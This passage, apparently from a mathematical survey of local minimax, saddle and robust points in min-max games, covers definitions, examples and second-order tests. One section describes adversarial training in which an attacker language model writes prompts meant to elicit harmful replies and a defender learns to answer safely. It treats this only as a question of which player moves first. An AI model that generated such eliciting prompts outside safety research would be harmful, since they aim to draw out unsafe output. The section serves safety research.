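At the origin, all the weight is on the second loss and both losses are zero, so the max-player cannot gain by changing the weights. If the weights stay fixed, the min-player can lower the second loss by choosing a small positive x, so the origin is not a local saddle point. But this move raises the first loss, and the max-player can respond by shifting some weight onto it. With a weight of ε on the first loss, the payoff is εx − x³, which is non-negative for x between 0 and √ε. A weight of 0.01 therefore cancels the gain from any move up to 0.1. If x is negative, the payoff is positive even if the weights stay fixed. The origin is therefore a local minimax point.

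### How large a reply does the max-player need?

The smallest possible radius function gives the distance the max-player must move to cancel the min-player's gain from a move of size δ. It varies widely between games, as the following examples at the origin show.

| Payoff | Where φ_ε is non-negative | Smallest h(δ) |
|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | for every x | 0 |
| xy − x³, with 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 | x ≤ √ε | δ² |
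| −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y² | \|x\| ≤ ε | δ |
| −x² + xy³ | \|x\| ≤ ε³ | δ^(1/3) |

The last payoff, from Zhang and colleagues, has the envelope ε³|x| − x². To cancel a move of 0.001 by the min-player, the max-player has to move by 0.1, which is 100 times as far. For a move of 0.000001, the reply must be 0.01, which is 10,000 times as far. The replies still shrink to zero as the moves do, so the origin is a local minimax point, but the ratio of reply to move grows without limit.

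Ma and colleagues call a local minimax point calm if it has a radius function that is at most a fixed multiple of δ when δ is small. The origin is calm in the first three games but not in the fourth. They observe that many examples in the literature are calm, and use calmness to derive optimality tests for payoffs with kinks and for constraint sets that need not be convex. Jin and colleagues do not bound the ratio of the radius to δ, because the max-player sees the min-player's choice before replying and so need not search a region of the same size.

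### Uniformly local minimax points

In the game −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y², x = 0 minimises the envelope only on the interval from −ε to ε, which shrinks to a single point as ε goes to zero. Moving from x = 0 to x = 0.05 raises the envelope from 0 to 0.00125 when ε is 0.1, leaves it at 0 when ε is 0.05, and makes it negative when ε is smaller. For any fixed x other than 0, the min-player gains by moving there if ε, which limits the max-player's reply, is small enough.

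Zhang and colleagues call a local minimax point uniformly local minimax if a single neighbourhood of x* works for every radius in the sequence. The origin of this game does not qualify. They prove that, under a mild continuity condition, the uniformly local minimax points are exactly the local saddle points.

Every local saddle point is uniformly local minimax, even without the continuity condition. At such a point, f(x, y*) ≥ f(x*, y*) for all x in some neighbourhood of x*. Since φ_ε(x) is at least f(x, y*), the same neighbourhood works for every small ε.

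The converse requires f to be upper semicontinuous in y, which means that for each x and every η > 0, the payoff f(x, y) is at most f(x, y*) + η when y is close enough to y*. The payoff at y* may be well above the payoffs at nearby points, but not well below them. Every continuous function is upper semicontinuous.

Suppose that (x*, y*) is uniformly local minimax, and let N be the neighbourhood that works for every radius in the sequence. Choose any x in N and any η > 0. By upper semicontinuity, there is a radius ε in the sequence so small that no reply within ε of y* raises the payoff above f(x, y*) + η. Therefore

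f(x*, y*) = φ_ε(x*) ≤ φ_ε(x) ≤ f(x, y*) + η.

Since η can be as small as we like, f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x in N. The min-player therefore has no better nearby choice against y*, and the point is a local saddle point. The proof needs a single neighbourhood because x stays fixed while ε goes to zero. If the neighbourhood shrank with ε, x would eventually fall outside it.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the result can fail without upper semicontinuity. Let

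f(x, y) = −x² if y = y*, and f(x, y) = x² for every other y.

If the max-player stays at y*, the min-player gains by moving away from x = 0, so (0, y*) is not a local saddle point. But if the max-player can move even slightly, it can raise the payoff from −x² to x². The envelope is therefore x² for every positive ε, and x = 0 minimises it over the whole line. The point is uniformly local minimax only because the payoff is discontinuous at y*.

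### Evtushenko's earlier definition

The Soviet mathematician Yuri Evtushenko had already studied a similar concept in *Some local properties of minimax problems* (1974). As Jin and colleagues restate his definition, (x*, y*) qualifies if it is a global minimax point of the game restricted to some neighbourhood of (x*, y*). Every local minimax point meets this condition. If δ is small enough that h(δ) ≤ δ₀, and the game is restricted to x within δ of x* and y within h(δ) of y*, then y* is the best reply to x*, and x* minimises the envelope.

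The converse is false, because Evtushenko's condition has to hold for only one neighbourhood, which may be large. Jin and colleagues give the example

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and −2π ≤ y ≤ 2π.

At x = 0, the payoff is −cos y, so the max-player's best replies are −π and π, each with a payoff of 1. If the min-player moves to x = 0.1, the peak near −π falls to about 0.94, but the one near π rises to about 1.06. If the min-player moves to x = −0.1 instead, the two peaks swap heights. The min-player therefore does best to stay at x = 0, and (0, −π) is a global minimax point. The point meets Evtushenko's condition if the neighbourhood is the whole domain.

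If we now restrict the max-player to y between −2π and 0, we remove the peak near π. The min-player can then lower the payoff by moving to x = 0.1, so (0, −π) no longer qualifies, however small a neighbourhood we choose. The payoff near the point has not changed, so Evtushenko's condition depends on the payoff far away. The point is not even stationary, since ∂f/∂x = 0.2y ≈ −0.63 there.

Testing one neighbourhood is not enough, because a point that passes the envelope test at one radius may fail at smaller ones. By the lemma about larger radii, it also passes at larger radii for which y* remains a best reply. In this example, (0, −π) passes at every radius of 2π or more, where the max-player can reach π, and fails at every smaller radius. Requiring the radii to shrink to zero rules out such points. The saddle test needs only one neighbourhood, because a point that passes it there also passes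 in every smaller one.

The objection may not apply to Evtushenko's definition as he intended it. In an English working paper also from 1974, *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Technique for Nonlinear Programming*, he defines a local maximin point, where the max-player leads. He again uses one fixed set of neighbourhoods but leaves the point itself out of the comparisons. This suggests he meant the inequalities to be strict, which would make the follower's best reply unique within its neighbourhood. He also states that both players' gradients are zero at every such point, which would be false if ties were allowed.

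If f is continuous and y* is the only best reply to x* within a closed, bounded neighbourhood, then the best replies to nearby x in that neighbourhood are all close to y*. Replies further away cannot affect the envelope near x*, so Evtushenko's condition implies that of Jin and colleagues. In the cosine example, the tie between −π and π lets a distant reply determine whether x = 0 is optimal.

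## How do the roles of the two players differ?

The saddle test treats the two players alike, but the minimax test makes the min-player the leader and the max-player the follower.

The table compares the conditions. Its last row describes the local maximin point, where the max-player goes first instead. The function ψ_ε(y), the mirror image of the local envelope φ_ε, is the smallest value of f(x, y) over all x within ε of x*.

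| Point | x* is a local minimiser of | y* is a local maximiser of |
|---|---|---|
| Local saddle point | f(x, y*) | f(x*, y) |
| Local minimax point | φ_ε(x), for every small ε > 0 | f(x*, y) |
| Local maximin point | f(x, y*) | ψ_ε(y), for every small ε > 0 |

### Leader and follower

Zhang and colleagues call y* a certificate. It proves the value of x* to the leader, because no nearby reply gives a higher payoff. In the game with payoff −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y², y = 0 certifies that x = 0 has value 0.

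At a local minimax point, the follower cannot do better by making a small change to its own action while the leader's stays fixed, but the leader may be able to do better by making a small change while the follower's stays fixed. In this game, the leader stays at x = 0 only because the follower would respond to a move.

In the local definition, y* also determines which replies count as nearby. In the game xy, x = 0 can be paired with any y under the global definition, but only (0, 0) is a local minimax point. At (0, 1), for example, every reply less than 1 away from y = 1 is positive, so the leader gains by choosing a negative x.

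Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, use Nash equilibria when the players act simultaneously and Stackelberg equilibria when one leads. To define a local Stackelberg equilibrium, they fix a neighbourhood for each player. The follower's best replies within its neighbourhood form a reaction curve, and the leader minimises the payoff along that curve. Because the neighbourhoods are fixed, this is the same condition that Jin and colleagues attribute to Evtushenko, and a reply far from y* can again determine whether x* is optimal.

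The differential Stackelberg equilibrium, which Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by using only derivatives at the point. The point must be stationary, B must be negative definite, and the payoff along the reaction curve must curve upwards at x*. Jin and colleagues observe that this definition assumes a well-defined, smooth best reply, and that under this assumption it describes exactly the strict local minimax points. It leaves out some other local minimax points, such as the origin in −x² + xy³, where B = 0.

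### When the max-player leads

A local maximin point of f is a local minimax point of −f with the players' names exchanged, so the results of the previous section also apply to local maximin points.

Suppose that (x*, y*) is both a local minimax point and a local maximin point. The follower's condition for a local minimax point gives f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) for every y near y*. The follower's condition for a local maximin point gives f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x near x*. These are the two inequalities that define a local saddle point. Conversely, every local saddle point is local minimax, as the previous section showed, and exchanging the players shows that it is also local maximin. The local saddle points are therefore exactly the points that are locally optimal whichever player leads.

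The origin of −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y² is local minimax but not a saddle point, so it cannot be local maximin. The max-player's condition as leader does hold, because

ψ_ε(y) = −(3/2)ε² − 2ε|y| − (1/2)y²

is largest at y = 0. The origin fails only because it asks the min-player to follow with its worst nearby reply.

A game can have a local minimax point in one place and a local maximin point in another without having a local saddle point. The example of Zhang and colleagues uses the smooth bump p(t) = exp(−1/(1 − t²)), which they set to zero when |t| ≥ 1. The first part of the payoff is

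f₁(x, y) = (xy − x²) p(x) p(y).

If the min-player moves from 0 to some x with |x| ≤ ε < 1, the max-player can answer with ε or −ε, whichever has the same sign as x. Then xy − x² = ε|x| − x², which is not negative, so the origin is a local minimax point. The second part, −f₁(y − 10, x − 10), is a copy of the game with the roles exchanged, so it has a local maximin point at (10, 10).

Zhang and colleagues checked numerically that neither of the two open boxes where the bumps are positive contains a local saddle point, and a short argument confirms this. In the first box, f₁ is zero on the lines x = 0 and y = x. The only stationary point on these lines is the origin, which is not a local saddle point because A is negative there. The lines divide the rest of the box into regions where f₁ is either positive or negative, and in each region the logarithm of |f₁| is strictly concave in x and in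 y separately. So f₁ has no local minimum in the min-player's variable where it is positive, and no local maximum in the max-player's variable where it is negative. A local saddle point requires both, so there is none in the first box. The same argument with the roles exchanged covers the second box. Outside the boxes the payoff is zero and every point is trivially a local saddle point, so the example works only if the players must stay inside the boxes.

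If an unconstrained quadratic game has both a local minimax point and a local maximin point, all its stationary points are saddle points. A local minimax point requires B ⪯ 0, and a local maximin point requires A ⪰ 0. Since the curvature of a quadratic payoff is the same everywhere, both conditions then hold everywhere.

### Local robust points: when both players guard

Zhang and colleagues also propose a symmetric concept, the local robust point, in which both players prepare for nearby moves by the opponent. At such a point, x* is a local minimiser of φ_ε for some sequence of radii that tends to zero, and y* is a local maximiser of ψ_ε for another such sequence. The radii may be zero, which means the opponent stays fixed, so the definition includes all local saddle, minimax and maximin points.

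It also includes points that are none of these, such as the origin in −x² + xy + y². The two envelopes there are

φ_ε(x) = ε² + ε|x| − x² and ψ_ε(y) = −ε² − ε|y| + y².

For every positive ε, x = 0 locally minimises the min-player's worst-case payoff over y within ε of 0, and y = 0 locally maximises the max-player's worst-case payoff over x within ε of 0. If ε = 0.1, moving from x = 0 to x = 0.05 raises the min-player's worst case from 0.01 to 0.0125. Each player stays at 0 only because it does not know exactly where the other will be. If the opponent were certain to stay at 0, either player would gain by moving, since the payoff would be −x² if the min-player moved and y² if the max-player moved.

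Local robust points are attractive because they do not require deciding which player leads. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be more realistic, since each player often has only a rough idea of the other's choice. Local robust points are still stationary in smooth, unconstrained games. They also include some points where gradient descent ascent (GDA) settles that the other concepts exclude. For example, Jin and colleagues constructed a quadratic game in which GDA settles at a point that is neither local minimax nor local maximin, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it is a local robust point.

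However, the condition can be very easy to meet. At the origin of −x² + y², both players have made their worst nearby choice, and the origin is not a local robust point. Adding 0.001xy makes it one, although the players' choices are hardly any better. The min-player's envelope becomes ε² + 0.001ε|x| − x², which has a local minimum at x = 0, but only compared with points up to 0.001ε away. The origin is still not a local minimax point, because the max-player could gain by moving.

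The shape of the neighbourhood also matters. Zhang and colleagues give the example

−x₂² + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + y₁²,

where each player chooses two numbers. If the max-player can move anywhere in a small square around the origin, it can push y₁ to the edge to collect y₁² and still use y₂ to punish a change in x₂. In a disc, moving y₂ leaves less room for y₁, and the punishment is too weak to deter the min-player. The origin is therefore a local robust point with squares but not with discs. For local minimax points, the lemma about larger radii rules this out, but its proof requires y* to be a best reply to x*.

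Common algorithms can also fail to converge to local robust points. In the game −x₁² + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + y₂², the first two terms have a local minimax point at the origin and the last two have a local maximin point there. Zhang and colleagues prove that GDA and two of its best-known variants cannot converge to the origin in this game, because the two halves require opposite step sizes.

### Who moves first in adversarial training and GANs?

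In adversarial training for image classifiers, the defender clearly moves first, because the classifier cannot change its weights between receiving an attacked image and classifying it. The training method of Mądry and colleagues follows the same order, computing a new attack against the current weights before each update.

The order of play is less clear in GANs. In the standard formulation the generator leads, but training often updates both networks at once. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, suggests that this may explain mode collapse, a common failure in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. A generator that leads does best by reproducing the data distribution, whereas one that follows faces a fixed discriminator and can put all its samples wherever the discriminator's score is highest. This is optimal because an average score cannot exceed the highest score,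 and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) includes a proof. Goodfellow argues that simultaneous gradient steps do not clearly favour either order, and often behave as if the discriminator led.

In the original GAN, the order of play can matter even if the minimax and maximin values are equal. The payoff is the average of log D over real samples plus the average of log(1 − D) over generated ones, where D is the discriminator's score, between 0 and 1. Suppose the discriminator moves first and its highest score is s. The generator can put all its samples where the score is s, so the payoff is at most log s + log(1 − s), which is largest at s = 1/2. The discriminator therefore does best by scoring everything 1/2, which gives a payoff of −log 4. This is also the minimax value if the generator can match the data. But every generator is a best reply to a constant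 score, even one that produces the same picture every time. Such a collapsed generator can be part of a global maximin point, though not of a global minimax point.

The experimental evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Goodfellow describes an experiment in which Metz and colleagues trained a GAN on a mixture of normal distributions in the plane. The generator produced one cluster at a time and moved on whenever the discriminator learned to reject it. A follower would behave this way, but the networks were cycling, so they had not settled at a maximin point. Metz and colleagues then let the generator take into account how the discriminator would respond over its next few training steps, a technique called unrolling. Unrolling ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced the problem, although full maximisation would have taken tens of thousands. However, Goodfellow reports that giving the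 discriminator several steps per generator step did not usually bring a clear improvement, and we would expect this to help too if the order of play were the whole explanation.

### Who moves first when language models attack each other?

Researchers now also use adversarial games to make language models safer. An attacker model writes prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and a defender model learns to answer safely.

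In *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker moves first because the defender sees the prompt before it replies. The goal is a subgame perfect equilibrium, where the defender gives its best reply to every possible prompt and the attacker chooses prompts with those replies in mind. If the defender always has a safe reply, such as a refusal, it never gives an unsafe one at this equilibrium, because the safe reply would earn a higher reward. A Nash equilibrium guarantees less, because it only requires the defender to give its best reply to prompts the attacker actually sends.

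*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) makes the defender the leader instead. The defender commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. The two papers do not really contradict each other, because the players in a conversation take turns and either can be treated as moving first.

If a move is a choice of weights rather than a single message, the defender usually leads. A developer releases a model, and attackers then look for its weaknesses. Leading doesn't disadvantage the defender if it can choose its reply to each prompt separately, because it can then prepare the best reply to every prompt in advance. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) makes this assumption when showing that its game has a unique Nash equilibrium. Real networks use the same weights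 for every prompt, so improving one reply can make another worse. The defender may then have to leave some weaknesses for the attacker to find, and the order of moves matters again.

Training often follows neither order. Wen and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium intractable for large models, so they alternate between the two models, training one while the other is frozen. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses a similar scheme and compares the two models to the generator and discriminator of a GAN. *DACE* (2026) keeps the game from *MAGIC* but reports that the attacker tends to settle on a few successful strategies while the defender forgets earlier attacks. To address this, *DACE* adds a reward for diverse attacks and retrains the defender on old ones.

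This resembles mode collapse, but the order of play alone does not explain it. In Wen and colleagues' game, an attacker that moves first can also maximize its average reward with a single prompt, because mixing in weaker prompts never raises that average. Diverse attacks help mainly because they train the defender to handle more prompts.

In some newer methods, the designers choose which player moves first. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes a game for finding responses on which several preference models (models that predict which of two responses people would prefer) disagree. The leader writes a response meant to keep disagreement low. The follower then reads it and writes a second response meant to make disagreement high. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, in which the language model leads and the model that scores its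 outputs follows.

### The case for simultaneous play

Paulus and colleagues train the attacker and defender at the same time. They argue that this is more realistic, since in practice attacks change as models change, and that training them in alternation can be inefficient and unstable. Their defender still sees each prompt before it replies, so only the weight updates are simultaneous.

This argument matters most when neither side can commit. The definition of a local minimax point assumes that the follower responds before the leader can benefit from a move. If a developer can keep changing its model while attackers take months to adapt, the developer may gain from a move that has no value under the minimax test. The saddle test, which holds the opponent fixed, then better predicts what the developer will do. The minimax test is more realistic if attackers adapt within hours.

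Paulus and colleagues report that their defender is safer and more useful than one trained with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which a single model plays both roles. This is only weak evidence for simultaneous updates, because they also used separate models and a different reward.

They also reject the assumption that the game is zero-sum. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. So they reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. A single payoff f cannot describe this game, and each player needs its own payoff function before either local test can apply.

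## How can derivatives show which kind of point one has found?

Both local definitions require comparing the payoff at one point with the payoffs at infinitely many nearby points, so we can't check them one comparison at a time. If f is smooth, its first and second derivatives at the point are usually enough to tell which kind of point it is. We assume for now that f is twice continuously differentiable and that neither player faces constraints.

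First derivatives cannot tell the two concepts apart, because Jin and colleagues proved that every local minimax point is stationary, as every local saddle point is. For the max-player this is immediate, since y* is a local maximiser of f(x*, y). For the min-player, suppose that it moves to a nearby x and that z is the max-player's best nearby reply. Then f(x, z) ≥ f(x*, y*), because x* minimises the envelope, and f(x*, y*) ≥ f(x*, z), because y* is the best nearby reply to x*. Together these give

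f(x, z) − f(x*, z) ≥ 0.

The two payoffs differ only in x, so for a small change in x, the difference between them is roughly the slope ∂f/∂x times that change. As x approaches x*, z approaches y*. If the slope at (x*, y*) were not zero, a small step downhill would make the difference negative, so the slope must be zero.

### The Schur complement test

Suppose that B is invertible. Since y* is a local maximiser, B ⪯ 0, so B is negative definite. As an earlier section explained, the follower then has a single best nearby reply y(x), and the point is local minimax exactly when x* is a local minimiser of f(x, y(x)). We can find the curvature of this function in three steps.

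1. Solve for the reply. It satisfies ∂f/∂y = 0 at (x, y(x)) for every x near x*. Differentiating this equation with respect to x gives Cᵀ + BR = 0, where R is the matrix of derivatives of y(x) at x*. So R = −B⁻¹Cᵀ, and if the leader moves by a small vector u, the follower moves by about Ru.
2. Substitute the reply into the payoff. By the chain rule, the slope of f(x, y(x)) is ∂f/∂x plus a term that contains ∂f/∂y. That term vanishes because the follower's slope is zero at its best reply, which leaves ∂f/∂x at (x, y(x)).
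3. Differentiate again. The leader's slope changes at the rate A because x moves and at the rate CR because y moves. The total is

S = A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ.

This matrix is the Schur complement. In the game −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y², A = −3, B = −1 and C = 2. The reply rate is R = 2. The Schur complement is −3 + 4 = 1, which equals the second derivative of the envelope x²/2 found earlier.

Jin and colleagues derived the resulting conditions, and Zhang and colleagues later recovered them from a more general theorem:

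- If (x*, y*) is a local minimax point and B is invertible, then B ≺ 0 and S ⪰ 0.
- If (x*, y*) is stationary, B ≺ 0 and S ≻ 0, then it is a local minimax point.

Points that meet the second set of conditions are the strict local minimax points. The saddle test has the same condition on B but looks at A where the minimax test looks at S. Since −B⁻¹ is positive definite, the term −CB⁻¹Cᵀ can only add curvature, so a point that passes with A also passes with S. When x and y are single numbers and B is negative, the formula becomes

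S = A + C²/|B|.

The follower's reply therefore penalizes the leader most for moving away when the interaction is strong, or when B is close to zero and the follower can move a long way before curvature offsets its gain. For the function −½x² + cxy − ½y², the origin fails the saddle test for every c because A = −1. The Schur complement there is c² − 1, so the origin is a local minimax point if |c| > 1 and not if |c| < 1.

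In higher dimensions, the added term is zero in any direction u with Cᵀu = 0. The follower has no useful reply to second order there, so uᵀAu must not be negative. A follower with m variables can offset negative curvature in at most m independent directions, so A has at most m negative eigenvalues at a local minimax point with invertible B. To find out whether the GANs measured by Berard and colleagues had reached a local minimax point, one would also need C.

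The test is inconclusive if S is positive semidefinite but has a zero eigenvalue. For example, S = 0 at the origin for both −½(x − y)² + x³ and −½(x − y)² + x⁴. The follower's best reply in both games is y = x, which leaves a payoff of x³ in the first and x⁴ in the second, and only x⁴ has a minimum at zero.

### Degenerate points and critical directions

At a degenerate point, B is not invertible, so the formula for S cannot be used. The simplest example is the bilinear game xy, where B = 0. In *Two-Timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) note that most earlier work left out such points, although they may well matter in over-parameterised training, where a network has more parameters than it needs to fit its data.

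The follower's condition is still B ⪯ 0. For the leader, Zhang and colleagues go back to the local envelope φ_ε and ask how steeply it rises as x leaves x* in some direction t. At x*, several replies within ε may be equally good for the follower, and any of them may become the best one once the leader moves. The slope of the envelope is therefore the largest value of

∂f/∂x(x*, y)ᵀ t

over all replies y within ε that tie with y*. It can be positive even at a stationary point, because only the reply y* itself has to give a slope of zero.

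The slope cannot be negative at a local minimax point. It also cannot fall as ε grows, since a larger radius only adds replies. So for each direction t, the slope is either positive for every small ε or zero for every small ε. Zhang and colleagues call t a critical direction if the slope is zero.

Only critical directions need a second-order test. In the others, the envelope rises in proportion to the distance, which outweighs any quadratic term if the move is small enough. For example, with the payoff −x² + xy³, every reply to x = 0 gives zero. The envelope, ε³|x| − x², rises from x = 0 with slope ε³ in both directions, so the origin is a local minimax point even though A = −2.

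Zhang and colleagues turn this into a sufficient condition. If y* is a local maximiser of f(x*, y) and the envelope has a positive slope in every direction for every small ε, the point is local minimax, whatever the second derivatives are. The condition also covers the origin of xy, where the slope is ε. A direction can be critical when its opposite is not. In x² + xy², the follower can increase f after a move to the right by choosing any nonzero y, but after a move to the left its best choice is y = 0.

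In a critical direction, the follower may still have a useful reply, but it has to give something up to make it. For a reply z near y*, let

L(z) = f(x*, y*) − f(x*, z) and g(z) = ∂f/∂x(x*, z)ᵀ t.

L is what the follower would lose by playing z if the leader stayed at x*, and g is the rate at which the payoff rises as the leader moves in the direction t against z. If the leader moves a distance s, the payoff changes by about

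½s² tᵀAt + s g(z) − L(z).

For any positive L, the last two terms add up to at most s²g²/(4L), whatever s is. The follower can therefore keep the payoff from falling only if tᵀAt + g²/(2L) is not negative, apart from an error that vanishes as s does. This gives the necessary condition of Zhang and colleagues, which every critical direction must satisfy:

tᵀAt + ½ limsup max(g(z), 0)² / L(z) ≥ 0, as z → y*.

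Here limsup means the largest value that the fraction approaches along any sequence of replies tending to y*, and the fraction is set to zero where L(z) = 0. If B is invertible, L is approximately quadratic in z − y* and g is approximately linear, and the left side equals tᵀSt, so the Schur complement test is a special case.

When B is not invertible, the extra term can depend on derivatives of higher order than the second. Consider

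f(x, y) = −x² − y⁶ + 4xy³

at the origin, where A = −2 and both B and C are zero. Second derivatives suggest that the follower cannot help. Since y = 0 is the only best reply to x = 0, both directions are critical. With t = 1, L = z⁶ and g = 4z³, so the extra term is ½ × 16 = 8 and the total is 6. The total for t = −1 is the same. Direct calculation agrees, because the follower's best reply satisfies y³ = 2x and leaves a payoff of 3x², whose second derivative is 6.

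Zhang and colleagues make this point with −x² − y⁴ + 4xy², but that example does not work. When x is negative, 4xy² cannot be positive, so the follower's best reply is y = 0 and the payoff falls to −x². The origin is therefore not a local minimax point. It also fails their own condition, because for t = −1 the extra term is zero and the total is −2.

They also prove a converse. A stationary point is local minimax if y* is a local maximiser, the inequality is strict in every critical direction, and L and g behave like powers of the distance as z moves away from a tied reply. The converse applies to xy³ − y⁶, where A, B and C are all zero at the origin. The extra term is 1/2, and the envelope is x²/4 near x = 0.

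### The restricted Schur complement

The extra term requires a search over replies, which is much harder than computing the eigenvalues of a matrix. Chae and colleagues therefore look for a test that uses only A, B and C. If the leader moves by u and the follower by v, twice the second-order change in the payoff is

uᵀAu + 2uᵀCv + vᵀBv.

When B is singular, the follower has flat directions, meaning vectors w with Bw = 0. If uᵀCw is not zero for one of them, the follower can answer the leader's move u with a large multiple of w, which raises the middle term without limit and leaves the last term at zero. The follower can therefore offset any negative curvature in A, so such a u needs no test.

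If u interacts with no flat direction, the follower's best reply is v = −B†Cᵀu. Here B† is the pseudoinverse of B, which inverts it along its curved directions and is zero along its flat ones. The expression then equals

uᵀ(A − C B† Cᵀ)u.

The restricted Schur complement is the matrix A − CB†Cᵀ confined to these remaining directions. To compute it, Chae and colleagues collect an orthonormal basis of them in the columns of a matrix U and form

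S_res = Uᵀ(A − C B† Cᵀ)U.

If B is invertible, there are no flat directions, every u remains and S_res has the same eigenvalues as S.

For example, let each player choose two numbers in the game

−(3/2)x₁² + 2x₁y₁ − (1/2)y₁² − 5x₂² + x₂y₂.

The follower's flat direction is y₂, which interacts with x₂, so only x₁ is left to test. The restricted Schur complement there is −3 + 4 = 1. The curvature of −10 in x₂ does not affect the test, because the follower can respond to a move in x₂ by changing y₂ to raise the objective, with no second-order loss.

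Zhang and colleagues had already found a matrix of this kind for quadratic games. In those games, a point is local minimax if and only if it is stationary, B ⪯ 0 and the restricted Schur complement is positive semidefinite. For other smooth payoffs, Chae and colleagues prove that every calm local minimax point has S_res ⪰ 0. A point is calm if its radius function h(δ) is at most a fixed multiple of δ.

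Ma and colleagues prove that at a calm local minimax point, for every u there is a v such that uᵀAu + 2uᵀCv + vᵀBv ≥ 0. When B ⪯ 0, this condition is equivalent to S_res ⪰ 0, so the two papers give the same test for smooth games without constraints.

The bound on h is needed because second derivatives describe the payoff well only when both players' moves are of similar size. In −x² + xy³, the follower's replies can be so much larger than the leader's moves that xy³ is as large as x². But xy³ contributes nothing to A, B or C, so the quadratic approximation leaves out the effect of the follower's reply entirely.

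If B is negative definite, every local minimax point is calm, so calmness is an extra restriction only at degenerate points. A follower that moves a distance d loses an amount proportional to d² and gains at most an amount proportional to δd from the interaction. When d is much larger than δ, the loss exceeds the gain, so the follower never needs to move that far.

Ma and colleagues also give a sufficient condition: a stationary point is a calm local minimax point if B ≺ 0 and every nonzero u has some v that makes the quadratic expression positive. Their proof uses B ≺ 0 only to ensure that y* is a local maximiser. If we can show this another way, S_res ≻ 0 is enough even when B is singular, because the max-player can answer a small move su with sv. We have to check y* separately because S_res ≻ 0 doesn't guarantee that it is a local maximiser. For x² + y³, the restricted Schur complement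 at the origin is 2, but the max-player can gain by increasing y.

The table compares the tests at the origin of several games.

| Payoff | Local envelope near x = 0 | S_res | Local minimax? | Calm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −(3/2)x² + 2xy − (1/2)y² | x²/2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| xy | ε\|x\| | no directions left | yes | yes |
| −x⁴ + 4x²y² − y⁴ | 3x⁴ | 0 | yes | yes |
| x³ − y² | x³ | 0 | no | no |
| −x² − y² | −x² | −2 | no | no |
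| −x² + xy³ | ε³\|x\| − x² | −2 | yes | no |
| −x² − y⁶ + 4xy³ | 3x² | −2 | yes | no |

### Strict non-minimax points

Chae and colleagues call a stationary point strict non-minimax if S_res has a negative eigenvalue or B has a positive one. They modelled the term on the strict saddle points of ordinary minimisation, which gradient descent almost always avoids. They want algorithms for games to avoid strict non-minimax points too.

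The name "strict non-minimax point" is not quite accurate, because it covers some local minimax points. A positive eigenvalue of B rules out a local minimax point, since the max-player can gain by moving, but a negative eigenvalue of S_res rules out only a calm one. For example, the origin of −x² + xy³ is a local minimax point under the definition of Jin and colleagues, but it counts as strict non-minimax because S_res = −2. An algorithm that avoids all strict non-minimax points will therefore also avoid some local minimax points.

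Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their condition narrows the set of points they consider, and suggest that one could also read it as a refinement of the definition. A good argument for that reading is that the origin of −x² + xy³ stops being a local minimax point if the follower incurs a penalty (η/2)‖y − y*‖² for moving away from y*, however small η > 0 is. The penalty makes B = −η and leaves C at zero, so the Schur complement is −2. For sufficiently small changes in x, the benefit xy³ of a small reply never exceeds the penalty.

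At a stationary point with B ⪯ 0 and S_res ≻ 0, by contrast, adding the penalty makes B negative definite, and the ordinary Schur complement is positive definite for every sufficiently small η. In the game xy, for instance, it is 1/η. The local minimax points that the restricted test wrongly rejects thus depend on the follower's replies carrying no penalty, or almost none, and even a slight penalty on the follower's parameters would remove them. This is a reason to prefer a narrower definition, but the test is still incorrect for the original one.

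### Constraints

When the players face constraints, a local minimax point may lie on the boundary, where the slopes need not be zero. Jiang and Chen, in *Optimality Conditions for Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems and Generative Adversarial Networks*, consider closed, convex sets X and Y. For a smooth payoff, the argument from the start of this section shows that no allowed direction may lower the payoff to first order for the min-player, or raise it to first order for the max-player:

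∂f/∂xᵀ(x − x*) ≥ 0 ≥ ∂f/∂yᵀ(y − y*) for every x in X and y in Y.

Their second-order conditions differ for the two players. The follower must satisfy wᵀBw ≤ 0 in each allowed direction w where its own slope is zero. The leader must satisfy vᵀAv ≥ 0 only in allowed directions v where its slope is zero against every reply near y*, not just against y* itself. In such directions the follower cannot change the leader's slope by moving, so the leader's condition depends only on the curvature A.

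Every local minimax point satisfies this condition, whether or not it is calm. For example, the origin is a local minimax point of −x² + xy³. The leader's slope at x = 0 is y³, which is nonzero for every reply y other than 0, so there is no direction to test and the origin satisfies the condition. But many points that are not local minimax also satisfy it. At the origin of −(3/2)x² + ½xy − ½y², the leader's slope against a reply y is y/2, so there is again no direction to test. The Schur complement there is −3 + ¼ = −2.75, however, so the origin is not a local minimax point.

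Jiang and Chen show that the asymmetry disappears if the follower's replies are much smaller than the leader's moves, so that h(δ)/δ tends to zero. The interaction term is then negligible to second order, and the leader must satisfy vᵀAv ≥ 0 for every direction v in which its slope at (x*, y*) is zero, as at a local saddle point.

Ma and colleagues obtain sharper conditions for calm points by keeping track of which replies the constraints allow. In the game

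−x² + 4xy − y²,

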